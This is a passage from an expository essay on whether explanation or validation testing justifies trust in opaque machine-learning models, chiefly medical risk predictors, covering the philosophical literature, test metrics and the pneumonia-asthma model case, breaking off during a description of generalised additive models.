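# Explanation or testing: what justifies trust in complex machine-learning systems

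## What justified trust means, and the two ways of earning it

Machine-learning systems find patterns in large numbers of past cases and apply them to new ones. Doctors, loan officers and judges now receive predictions from such systems. The most accurate systems are often so complex that nobody, including their builders, can follow how a particular input led to a particular output. Anyone who has to act on the output therefore needs to know what evidence would make it reasonable to rely on the system.

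Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and a model that processes the hospital's records puts his risk of a heart attack in the next month at 12 per cent. The doctor has to decide whether to keep him in or send him home. She can ask why he got this score, which might be due to his blood test, his age, or some quirk of the record that has nothing to do with his heart. She can also ask how often such scores are right, that is, whether about twelve in a hundred of the patients scored near 12 per cent go on to have a heart attack within a month. The first answer would be about this patient, while the second would be about a group he belongs to and would leave open whether something sets him apart from the rest of them.

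A system may be opaque because it is complex, because a company or state keeps its workings secret, or because the user lacks technical training. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) adopts this distinction from Jenna Burrell. The dispute between explanation and testing is mostly about the opacity that comes from complexity, which would remain even if the system's workings were disclosed and its users were trained.

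### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Part of the disagreement is verbal, because people use "trust" for several different things. Trust in the ordinary sense is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) gives two cases in which the attitude doesn't match the property. A judge may put great trust in a racially biased program that assesses defendants. An elderly driver may distrust a navigation system that would take him home safely every time.

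Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, separates perceived trust, which people report on a questionnaire, from demonstrated trust, which they show through their behaviour when they rely on the machine for a task they could have done themselves. The two can differ, as when a doctor says she has no faith in a risk score but still sends home everyone who scores low.

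*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives the most careful definition. A person trusts a model when she believes that it will keep to some contract and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. The contract is an explicit or implicit statement of what the model should do, and in what context. Trust requires risk, so a doctor who has already made up her mind and merely glances at the model's score is not trusting it. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract, so we can judge whether it is trustworthy only for a specified task. The chest-pain model might rank this hospital's patients well but do much worse for women than for men, in which case it would keep one contract and break another.

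Kästner and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a system is trustworthy to a particular person only if it works properly and that person would be justified in believing so. A new cancer detector can then be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to her friend the oncologist, who has no insight into it. Under this definition, an explanation can help make a system trustworthy by giving the user good reasons to believe that it works properly. If trustworthiness were only a capability of the model, explanations would matter only as one possible way of finding out about that capability.

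### Why more trust is not better trust

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. They test this by asking whether the user's trust would change if someone changed the model's ability to keep the contract. Suppose the doctor trusts the score because it appears on a fast, attractive screen. The screen does correlate with quality, because well-funded projects tend to have both good screens and good models. But if someone quietly degraded the predictions and left the screen alone, her trust would stay the same. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model always performs well. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that appropriate trust need not be warranted, though warranted trust will mostly be appropriate.

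Justified trust is reliance on a system for a stated task, backed by good evidence that the system does that task well enough. What counts as well enough depends on the stakes and on what the doctor would do without the score. A model's quality usually influences people's trust through evidence, so justified trust and warranted trust tend to go together.

Raising trust is therefore different from justifying it. Trusting a model more than it deserves leads to misuse, while trusting it too little leads people to neglect a tool that would have helped them. If the model is poor, a good explanation ought to lower the user's trust. Miller points out that an experiment in which one style of explanation earns higher trust ratings than another is uninformative unless the experimenters know how far the participants should have trusted the model. Miller, like Jacovi and colleagues, therefore wants experimenters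 to vary the model's quality deliberately and check whether trust changes with it.

Much work on explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making a model's outputs intelligible to people, has made a simpler assumption. Kästner and colleagues collected statements of it from across the literature and condensed them into the Explainability-Trust-Hypothesis: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." They reject the hypothesis in this general form. The psychological evidence was mixed when they wrote, and an explanation might fail to raise trust for simple reasons. The user may already trust the system completely, or may be unable to understand or use the explanation. The explanation may also expose a fault in the system, and the user's trust should then fall, which is hardly an objection to giving explanations.

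Kästner and colleagues instead propose that explanations support trustworthiness, because a person who understands a system is better placed to justify the belief that it works. They present this as an epistemological claim, which no survey of users' feelings could settle. They leave it to further research to determine which explanations do this and under which conditions.

### The explanation view and the validation view

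Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust, which correspond closely to the doctor's two questions. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its outputs, and that process has to match her prior ideas of good reasoning on the task. A layperson who reads a small decision tree for a specialist medical problem may meet the first requirement but not the second, because she can follow every step without knowing whether the tree is sensible. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour and is essentially trust in the method used to evaluate it. People judge doctors in both ways, by the studies they cite and by their record of correct diagnoses.

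The two sources can yield the same information. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than chance. An explanation then reveals a bias that makes the model more reliable for some kinds of case than for others. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but the user can now anticipate when it will be right, and so has more reason to trust it on those cases. A test that reported accuracy separately for each kind of case could also have revealed this pattern.

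In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) prefers to speak of justified use rather than trust because, on a standard philosophical distinction, genuine trust requires the trusted party to have the right motives, and a program has no motives. Holm also names the two rival positions. The Explanation View is that a clinician is justified in using a black-box output in a medical decision only if she is offered an explanation that enables her to understand why the model produced it. The Validation View is that she is justified in using the output if the device has met the safety and reliability standards for drugs and medical devices.

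One of these statements makes explanation necessary and the other makes validation sufficient, so they conflict only over a device that has passed its tests but comes without an explanation. Someone who insists on explanations can also insist on tests, and someone content with tests can still welcome explanations as an aid to finding bugs. Theunissen and Browning (2022) reject both positions in *Putting explainable AI in context*, arguing that doctors don't need an explanation of each output but do need more than an accuracy score. They call for an "institutional explanation", an account of what the designers were trying to achieve, how doctors shaped the design, and who is responsible for keeping the system accurate over time.

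Hildt adopted Holm's labels in 2025 and made the validation view a matter of degree, with the need for explanation shrinking as a tool becomes more accurate and reliable. Gerdes's *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (2024) draws nearly the same contrast, between an "explanation-centric" and a "validation-centric" approach. The two positions need looser wording to apply outside medicine. The explanation view is that users need to know why a system gives its outputs before they can justifiably trust it. The validation view is that tested performance, with known limits and failures, is the better ground for trust. This version of the validation view is weaker than Holm's, since the better of two grounds might still not be enough to justify trust.

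Doctors appear to value both explanation and testing. Holm quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who imagines a developer complaining that no doctor will accept a bare verdict of cancer from a neural network, because doctors want to know why. But the German medical students interviewed for *Clinicians' roles and necessary levels of understanding* (2024) treated scientific proof of benefit as the most important starting point for using such a tool. The ethical literature is also divided. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024), a systematic review of arguments about AI decision support, covers 44 publications. Of these, 27 hold that explainability is not a requirement and 17 that it is, though some of the 27 say the answer depends on context. A smaller review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*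 (2025), covers 34 publications and finds no consensus and no shift towards either side over time.

### Kinds of explanation

Some of the disagreement persists because people use "explanation" for very different things. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can see how each input affects the output. Hildt's examples include logistic regression, which combines weighted inputs into a probability, and decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) uses trees of different sizes to distinguish transparency from understanding, since a huge tree is transparent but too large for a reader to understand.

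A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, often by fitting a simpler model that imitates the complex one around a single case. For images, it is often a saliency map, which colours the pixels said to have mattered most. Because the method is separate from the model, its account may be wrong. *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter et al., 2024) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the workings of the model, from plausibility, which is how convincing a person finds it. The doctor can judge plausibility, but not faithfulness, by looking at the explanation, so a plausible but unfaithful one would give her unwarranted trust.

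Some methods are hard to assign to either side. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (2026), a review of systems that assign diagnosis codes to clinical notes, groups attention weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Both are signals from inside the model that indicate which words may have influenced a prediction. Writers often count methods based on them as intrinsic explanations, even though the model remains too complex to read. Researchers still dispute whether attention weights reflect the real decision process. Writers also have no agreed definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability" and often use the words interchangeably, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (2026).

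Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as this patient's 12 per cent. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all inputs, which a hospital would want to know before buying it.

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, also report that researchers increasingly treat explainability as varying with context, audience and purpose. A developer wants to find and fix errors. Theunissen and Browning observe that most technical explanations suit this purpose, and that a layperson may need an explanation of the explanation. The user, here the doctor, wants grounds for following the score or overriding it. The person affected, here the patient, has to consent to treatment. Where a model helps to allocate scarce care, *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) argues that accuracy alone is not enough, because fair procedure requires explainability.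 A regulator has to decide whether anyone may use the tool. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026) suggests that regulators could assess tools with no transparent logic on their justifiability, and points out that doctors have long prescribed medicines such as aspirin without fully understanding why they work.

### Kinds of test, and what their numbers mean

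Tests of a risk model usually yield a few standard figures, including sensitivity and specificity. Suppose nine patients received risk scores. The four who later had a heart attack scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five who stayed well scored 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the hospital raises an alarm at every score above 0.5, it catches three of the four heart attacks, a sensitivity of 75 per cent. It correctly raises no alarm for four of the five healthy patients, a specificity of 80 per cent. Moving the threshold trades one for the other. Lowering it to 0.25, for example, raises the sensitivity to 100 per cent but reduces the specificity to 60 per cent.

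The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the model ranks cases, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the heart-attack patient has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

None of these figures quite measures how often such scores are right, which was the doctor's question. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged but make each stated risk badly wrong. Calibration, a separate property, is whether a stated 12 per cent corresponds to twelve heart attacks in a hundred patients. How often an alarm is right also depends on how common the condition is. With the sensitivity and specificity above, if 100 of 1,000 patients will have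 a heart attack, the hospital gets 75 true alarms and 180 false ones, so about 29 per cent of alarms are right. If only 20 of the 1,000 will have one, it gets 15 true alarms and 196 false ones, so about 7 per cent are right.

How much a test score is worth depends on where the test cases came from. In a held-out test, developers set aside part of their data before training and test the finished model on it. This takes little extra work, but the test cases share the peculiarities of the training cases. These may include shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to a particular ward, a model can rely on the ward's name and still do well on held-out patients from the same hospital. External validation tests the model on data from a different place, time or population. Theunissen and Browning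 describe a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90 per cent accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred images but often failed in practice on blurred and badly lit ones.

In a stress test, testers choose or alter inputs to provoke a particular failure rather than to represent ordinary use. Jacovi and colleagues see this control over inputs as the main strength of test sets, because a tester can test one contract specifically, for instance by comparing a model's performance on people of different races.

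All these tests examine the model by itself. A randomised trial randomly assigns patients or clinicians to groups with or without the system and compares their outcomes, so it measures the combined effect of the model and the people who use or ignore it. *Framework for Classifying Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Algorithms in Clinical Medicine* (2023) notes that validation in medicine refers to patient outcomes, and that technically correct outputs are not enough. A vendor and a physician may therefore mean different things when they call a model "validated".

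Monitoring continues the testing on real cases once the system is in use, and can pick up changes in the patients or the equipment that no earlier test could have included. But nobody controls which cases arrive, and the correct answer may never become known. Using the model can also distort the record. If doctors admit and treat everyone with a high score, they may prevent some of the heart attacks the model warned of, and those correct warnings will then look like false alarms.

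## The argument that medicine should ask for validation, not explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London used cases like these in the best-known defence of the validation view, a 2019 essay in the *Hastings Center Report*. He argued that if medicine accepts a drug because trials show that it works, it has no good reason to reject an accurate model merely because nobody can explain how it reaches its outputs.

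### London's argument

London begins with an expectation he wants to weaken, that experts should be able to explain why their advice is right. People have thought of experts this way since the ancient Greeks. The expectation is reasonable in structural engineering, because an engineer knows nearly everything that affects whether a bridge will stand and can justify each decision from known causes. London says medical experts know far less about the systems they intervene in.

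1. Medicine relies on many treatments whose mechanism nobody knows, because experience or trials have shown that they work.
2. Medicine's causal theories are incomplete and have often been wrong, so a convincing account of why a treatment should work is weak evidence that it does.
3. Where causal knowledge is this poor, careful testing is a better ground for relying on something than an explanation of it.
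4. Testers can measure how accurate a machine-learning model is at a stated task, whether or not anyone understands it.
5. Patients come to harm when doctors use a less accurate model than they could have had.
6. Therefore regulators should restrict each model to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate, and should not require explanations across the board.

London has good evidence that medical theories mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials proved them wrong. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped their trial early because people taking the supplements had more cancers and deaths than the control group. About nine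 in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half the drugs that reach the last phase of trials before approval fail there.

These theories are all about the body, but the explanation a doctor wants from a chest-pain model is about a program. The failure of a theory of cancer does not show that an account of a program's calculations is unreliable. London answers that even a correct account of the calculations would reveal only associations in the data, and that users would be tempted to treat these as causes. He cites a model that linked the entry "cocaine test: negative" to a higher risk of hospital readmission. A doctor cannot learn from this link how to keep the patient out of hospital, since nobody supposes that the negative result causes the readmission.

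That seems right as an objection to using explanations to guide treatment, but it has less force against using them to judge the model. A doctor who learns that the score depends on a drug test can check whether her own hospital orders that test for the same sort of patient. If it doesn't, she has a reason to distrust the score there.

London also points out that doctors' judgement is opaque. A clinician who adapts a trial result to an older or sicker patient draws on associations that she often can't state, and two equally qualified colleagues might disagree. One can at least question a colleague, although her answer may be a rationalisation after the fact. Clinicians also judge their own performance poorly. London observes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their ability to predict and undervalue statistical methods that often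 do better.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) answer seven criticisms of explainable AI. They call the choice between evaluation and explanation a false dichotomy. They argue that every medical tool should be thoroughly evaluated by default, and that whether it also needs explanation depends on its use. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need it, while a tool that predicts complications might, if doctors are to weigh the reasons behind the risk.

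London could accept most of this. He rejects a blanket requirement for explanation, and Cinà and colleagues don't ask for one, since they doubt that current techniques are mature enough to be required. The two sides differ over how much explanation adds to testing. Cinà and colleagues think it can make some tests unnecessary. Trials are slow and expensive, and most drug trials fail, so they would have developers use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins.

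London uses the same failure rate for the opposite purpose, as a sign that the theories behind new drugs are worth little. The figure doesn't settle the matter for either side, because it shows that screening by theory lets through many treatments that don't work, but not how many more would fail without that screening.

### What an explanation tells a doctor about one patient

London's case would stand even if explanations of models were accurate. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) add, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, that current explanations are a poor guide to the individual patient. They think the techniques can help with global explanations, but that readers of a local explanation usually can't tell whether it makes sense and fall back on intuition.

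Saliency maps show how this happens. Suppose a map colours the part of a scan that contains a kidney. The map shows where the model responded, but not what it responded to. A doctor who sees a kidney in the coloured area will naturally draw on her own knowledge and assume that the model recognised it, although the same colouring could come from a scar or a flaw in the image. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023), which otherwise defends interpretability, makes a similar point about breast scans. Even if the highlighted features look relevant, a physician who disagrees with the model has little reason to change her mind, because she has learned what influenced the verdict but not why it is a good one.

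An auditor with thousands of maps is better placed. If the maps often highlight the corner where a hospital prints its label, she may suspect that the model relies on the label, and she can test this by covering the corner and running the images again. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, reports that she wanted explanations for this kind of auditing and wanted doctors at the bedside to be told when the model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data came from a different population. For clinical use, Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous internal and external validation as the more direct way to achieve the goals people associate with explanation.

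Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images, where a single pixel has no meaning of its own. If an explanation picks out body-mass index and blood glucose from a patient's health record, the doctor knows what these are and may be able to judge whether the prediction is sensible. She might reject it because the system treats a laboratory result she finds worrying as harmless. Doctors who check reasons this way could notice faults that affect many patients and report them.

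The two kinds of data do differ in this way, but less than Cinà and colleagues suggest. With a named feature, the doctor doesn't have to guess what the model used, but she may still have to guess why it matters, as the negative cocaine test shows. She is also likely to accept a familiar feature for the same reason she accepted the kidney. Cinà and colleagues admit that users more readily believe explanations that confirm their views. They compare this with the misuse of p-values, which most people see as a reason for better training rather than for giving up significance tests. Whether training would work as well here is an empirical question, and experiments with clinicians have had some discouraging results.

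In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues trace the problem with post hoc explanations to how they are produced. The usual method fits a simple function to the complex model's predictions rather than to patients' outcomes. The match can't be perfect, because then the simple function could replace the complex one. The complex model still makes the decisions, so the doctor receives a rationale from one function for the output of another. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding".

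Suppose the simple function produces the same output as the complex model for 95 of 100 patients. For the other five, the doctor reads reasons for an output that the model did not produce. Even for the 95, the function and the model may rely on different features. Although people often recommend such explanations as an aid to accountability, Babic and colleagues therefore expect them to hinder investigations into mistakes. Their criticism exempts inherently interpretable models, because the explanation of such a model is the function that produces its output.

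*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an approximation can still be useful. It may help doctors to understand roughly how the system behaves and to justify their decisions, and it may make the doctor and the system more accurate together. This is surely correct in principle, since people often use simplified maps and rules of thumb. But people who use a map generally know what it leaves out, whereas a doctor seldom knows for which patients the simple function gives a different answer from the complex one. The claim about joint accuracy also needs evidence from practice. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that prospective studies of whether explanations improve diagnosis or treatment are still scarce, so defenders of explanation are asking doctors to rely on a method whose benefit few people have tested.

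### When a less accurate model might help patients more

Hatherley and colleagues dispute London's assumption that lower accuracy means more harm. A diagnostic model helps a patient only if doctors act on its output, and they may ignore it. Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. It is most common among experts in the task, and among people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake or who find it opaque.

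A calculation shows how this could reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose doctors alone diagnose 80 per cent of patients correctly, an opaque model 92 per cent and an interpretable one 88 per cent. Suppose also that doctors follow the opaque model half the time and the interpretable one 90 per cent of the time, regardless of whether the model is right. They will then be right for 86 per cent of patients with the opaque model (half of 92 plus half of 80) and about 87 per cent with the interpretable one. The less accurate model leads to slightly more correct diagnoses because doctors follow it more often. If they also followed the opaque model 90 per cent of the time, they would be right for about 91 per cent of patients with it.

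The argument therefore depends on how doctors behave, and reputation or training might change that as much as interpretability would. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that the less accurate model may do better in some cases, and they accept that opaque systems could bring large benefits. They add that doctors want different things from a system. In one study they discuss, some pathologists wanted the most accurate verdict possible, while others only wanted the system to point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves. Members of the public on citizens' juries, however, were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

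This shows that testing a model by itself is the wrong approach, but it gives no reason to prefer explanation to testing. London had already asked for prospective trials that compare a system with ordinary care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. If interpretability helps doctors use a model better, such a trial can detect the benefit. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may also be rarer than both sides assume. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models can often match complex ones on data with meaningful features.

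### Reliability without understanding

Cassie Kozyrkov, when she was Google's chief decision scientist, compared testing a model to examining a student. A teacher judges a student by his answers to questions he hasn't seen before, without inspecting his brain. The comparison explains well why developers hold back some of their data for testing, since a student who has memorised the answers to old papers will do badly on new ones. But a teacher also knows a good deal about how people learn. She can assume that a student who adds correctly in one classroom will do so in another, whereas a model that relies on a shortcut, such as the name of a ward, may fail in a new setting.

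Shen (2022) generalizes the idea in *Trust in AI*, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run the model at will is both. Ordinary life seems to show that interpretability is unnecessary. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and people with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop. Interpretability is also not sufficient, because someone can read every rule in a model without knowing how often the rules give the right answer.

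Shen, like Jacovi and colleagues, describes trust in terms of a contract, but defines the contract mathematically. It consists of the kinds of case for which the user wants to rely on the model, the tasks the model should perform on them, and a rule for deciding whether it has succeeded. The user then asks how likely the model is to succeed, given her evidence about its behaviour. If she can obtain plenty of cases of the kind named in the contract, she can estimate the answer by running the model on a sample, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. If she can't, because the patients she cares about will only arrive after the hospital has installed the system, she has to infer the answer from other cases, and no sample size will make that inference safe by itself.

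It is less clear, then, that running the model is sufficient, because testers have only the patients in their data. They would need nothing more if they could run it on every future patient and learn the correct diagnoses. Shen allows that interpretability can help here, because it may require less data and can work even when the user has not fully specified the contract. But he sees a drawback in having to decide whether to trust the explanation as well.

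Philosophers have defended a similar position using reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this theory, a person can know the time by looking at a good clock, even if she doesn't know how clocks work. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the theory to computer simulations in 2018 under the name "computational reliabilism". They argued that although nobody can survey every step of a complex computation, researchers can justifiably believe its results if they have good evidence that the process is reliable. They named four sources of such evidence: verification and validation, checks on whether results hold when a model's assumptions change, the track record of similar methods, and expert knowledge.

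Durán and Karin Jongsma extended this to medical AI in 2021. They added that a justified belief in the output doesn't by itself justify the treatment, because the doctor still has to consider what is desirable for the patient. Maya Krishnan's "Against Interpretability" (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to other ends, such as justified belief or the avoidance of discrimination. She concludes that they should pursue those ends directly, and that other methods may work better.

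All of these positions leave open what justifies calling a process reliable outside the conditions in which people have tested it. Suppose a model gives the right answer for 920 of 1,000 patients, or 92 per cent, but for only 30 of the 50 patients over 85, or 60 per cent. When an 86-year-old woman arrives, the process that produces her result could be called 92 per cent reliable or 60 per cent reliable, depending on whether she is grouped with all patients or with those over 85. If she also has a rare kidney disease that no test patient had, there may be no figure for people like her. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Every judgement belongs to many kinds of process, and they may differ in reliability.

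More detailed tests help when the relevant groups are known. If the hospital moves the model to a clinic where half the patients are over 85, the hospital can predict an accuracy of about 77 per cent, midway between the two age groups' accuracies of 94 and 60 per cent. But this assumes that the model will be as accurate for each age group at the clinic as it was at the hospital, which results from the hospital alone can't establish. Support for the assumption could come from a new test at the clinic, the model's success at several other clinics, or evidence about which features the model uses and whether they mean the same thing at the new clinic.

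Only the last of these involves an explanation, and it is the weakest of the three if a new test is possible, though it becomes more valuable when one isn't. Reliabilists can accept it fairly easily, since Durán and Formanek already count expert knowledge among their four sources, and that could reasonably include knowledge of what a model responds to.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

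Babic and colleagues compare medical AI systems to what economists call credence goods, which people use because they trust someone else's assessment of them. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they have a good enough reason to rely on it because they know that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it and that other experts continue to examine it.

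Cinà and colleagues object that users of different medical tools need different degrees of understanding. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because operators need to control how the machines can fail. They also argue that doctors' tolerance of drugs whose workings are poorly understood doesn't show that doctors should be content with them. Both points are fair, but a radiography operator needs to know how the machine fails, not necessarily why it produces each image, and tests can reveal much of how it fails.

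The more serious difficulty with the comparison is that drug approval has features that many AI products have lacked. A drug is a fixed product with the same compound in every tablet, so a trial of some tablets is evidence about the rest. But developers can update software after a test, and even unchanged software may lose accuracy when a hospital buys new scanners or changes how it records patient data. Drugs are also given to new patients, but they act on human physiology, which probably varies less between hospitals than equipment and record-keeping do, so their trial results should apply more widely.

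New drugs also have to go through clinical trials. In 2021, Babic and colleagues reported that the FDA had cleared most AI-based devices because they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, usually without any clinical trial. Researchers have since run randomised trials of some unexplained systems, including ones for breast screening. But a physician who relies on a device cleared for its similarity to an older one, without a trial of its own, doesn't have the assurance that trials provide for drugs. Babic and colleagues therefore want regulators to require well-designed trials for riskier devices. They would also let users run a device on altered inputs, so that a doctor could see how a score would change if one test result were different.

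Once a drug is on sale, doctors report suspected side effects and regulators look for patterns in the reports. A rash or a failing liver may lead someone to suspect the drug. But when a model misses a cancer, the case looks like any other late diagnosis, and the patient's doctor may never connect the delay with the software, so hospitals would have to look for such errors deliberately.

London's proposal would supply most of what is missing. He wants each model to have a label stating its approved uses, as a drug's label states its indications. He also wants tests on several datasets to find where accuracy breaks down, prospective trials, and repeated audits as clinical conditions change. Few products met that standard when he wrote. The comparison with drugs supports unexplained models that have passed such a programme, but not models that have only a high score on held-out data.

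Lithium suggests that knowing something about how a drug behaves in the body helps doctors apply trial results to new kinds of patients. Doctors don't know why lithium steadies mood, but they do know that it leaves the body through the kidneys and becomes poisonous at doses not far above the useful one. They can therefore predict that an ordinary dose may be dangerous for someone with failing kidneys, without waiting for a trial in such patients. So even the standard example of an unexplained drug comes with a good deal of causal knowledge, which doctors can use where they lack trial evidence.

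In the beta-carotene trial, by contrast, a plausible mechanism led researchers to expect a benefit, but the treatment did harm. The cases differ partly in the quality of the theory, since the route by which lithium leaves the body is well established. They also differ in how the theory is used. A false warning about kidneys would make a patient somewhat more cautious than necessary, while a false promise of protection from cancer exposed people to a harmful treatment. The same asymmetry seems to hold for models. Learning that a model relies on the name of a ward is a good reason to withhold it from other hospitals until someone has tested it there, but its reliance on clinically plausible features is a much weaker reason to skip the test.

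### From medicine to regulation

In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) extend the argument from healthcare to finance and criminal justice. They want regulators to make validation central because it deals with outcomes and because they expect it to be cheaper and easier to apply widely than explanation. They sort systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. Systems that are both are the best, but in their view tend to be simple models or to serve low-stakes purposes. Explainable systems that have not yet passed validation may be suitable for supervised experiments. Systems that are neither valid nor explainable need strict control and sometimes prohibition.

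The dispute is over systems that are valid but opaque. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would allow their use subject to validation before and after release, independent auditors, and liability rules that make developers pay for the harm they cause. They don't want validation to become an excuse for secrecy, and would require developers to invest in explanation where it is affordable and brings significant benefits. Blackman reviews the medical literature and reaches a compatible conclusion, finding a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously but not against every unexplained medical tool. Babic and colleagues make an exception for allocating scarce treatment such as dialysis, where they would give up some accuracy for an interpretable model.

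The scheme's weak point is that Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel treat validity as a property that places a system in one category or another. A chest-pain model may be valid for one hospital's patients this year but not for another hospital's patients, or for the same hospital's patients two years later. A regulator would have to specify the place, population and date for which the label applies. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel leave it to future research to establish how far anyone can assess validity in systems that change.

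## A pneumonia model whose fault showed in its rules and not in its test score

A model can also become invalid because a hospital starts to act on it. The best-known example comes from the mid-1990s, when researchers at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped that hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for them, safer than a hospital ward. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another it led by about 0.02. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) trained eleven models on 1,601 patients, tested them on 686 others, and also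 found that a neural network did best. But the 1990s team decided that the networks were too risky to try on patients, and chose logistic regression.

The reason came from another model the team had tried, a program that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate but easy to read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The rule reflected a real pattern in the data, though it seemed absurd. Asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

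The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by deleting that feature or retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about what else the networks might have learned. Caruana and colleagues give the example that if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, a network might rate them as low-risk and recommend sending them home, and nobody would see a rule to that effect. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

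### Why a good test score was no protection

An example with invented numbers shows how a model can be accurate on held-out patients and still do harm. A hospital tests a model on 1,000 past pneumonia patients whose records were not used to train it. Of these, 100 had asthma. They all went to intensive care, and 5 died. The other 900 received ordinary hospital care, and 99 died. The model predicts a risk of death of 5 per cent for asthmatic patients and 11 per cent for everyone else, which matches the death rate in each group.

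The hospital then sends home anyone whose predicted risk is below 6 per cent. If a quarter of asthmatic patients with pneumonia would die without hospital treatment, then among the next 1,000 patients, 25 of the 100 with asthma die instead of 5, and total deaths rise from 104 to 124.

Correcting the model would make its test result worse. A version that gave asthmatic patients a risk of 25 per cent would keep them in hospital and prevent the extra deaths. But it would overstate the risk for asthmatic patients in the held-out data fivefold, because they had all received intensive care.

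The test measured how well the model predicts P(death | patient's features, usual care). To decide whom to send home, the hospital needs P(death | patient's features, sent home). The two probabilities can differ for any group that doctors already treat differently, and records of past care are direct evidence only of the risk under usual care.

External validation might not have revealed the fault either. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) derived a rule that sorts pneumonia patients into five risk classes, and checked it on 38,039 inpatients and another 2,287 inpatients and outpatients. A check on that scale is good evidence that a rule works beyond the patients it came from. But if the hospitals used for validation also send asthmatic patients to intensive care, asthma will appear protective there too.

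### An additive model that doctors can read and edit

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model. This kind of model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here y is the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so E[y] is the probability of death. Each xⱼ is a feature such as age, and the curve fⱼ converts its value into a contribution to the risk score. β₀ is the starting score. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is the logarithm of the odds, so the model adds the contributions to β₀ and converts the total into a probability. Logistic regression is the special case in which every fⱼ is a straight line.

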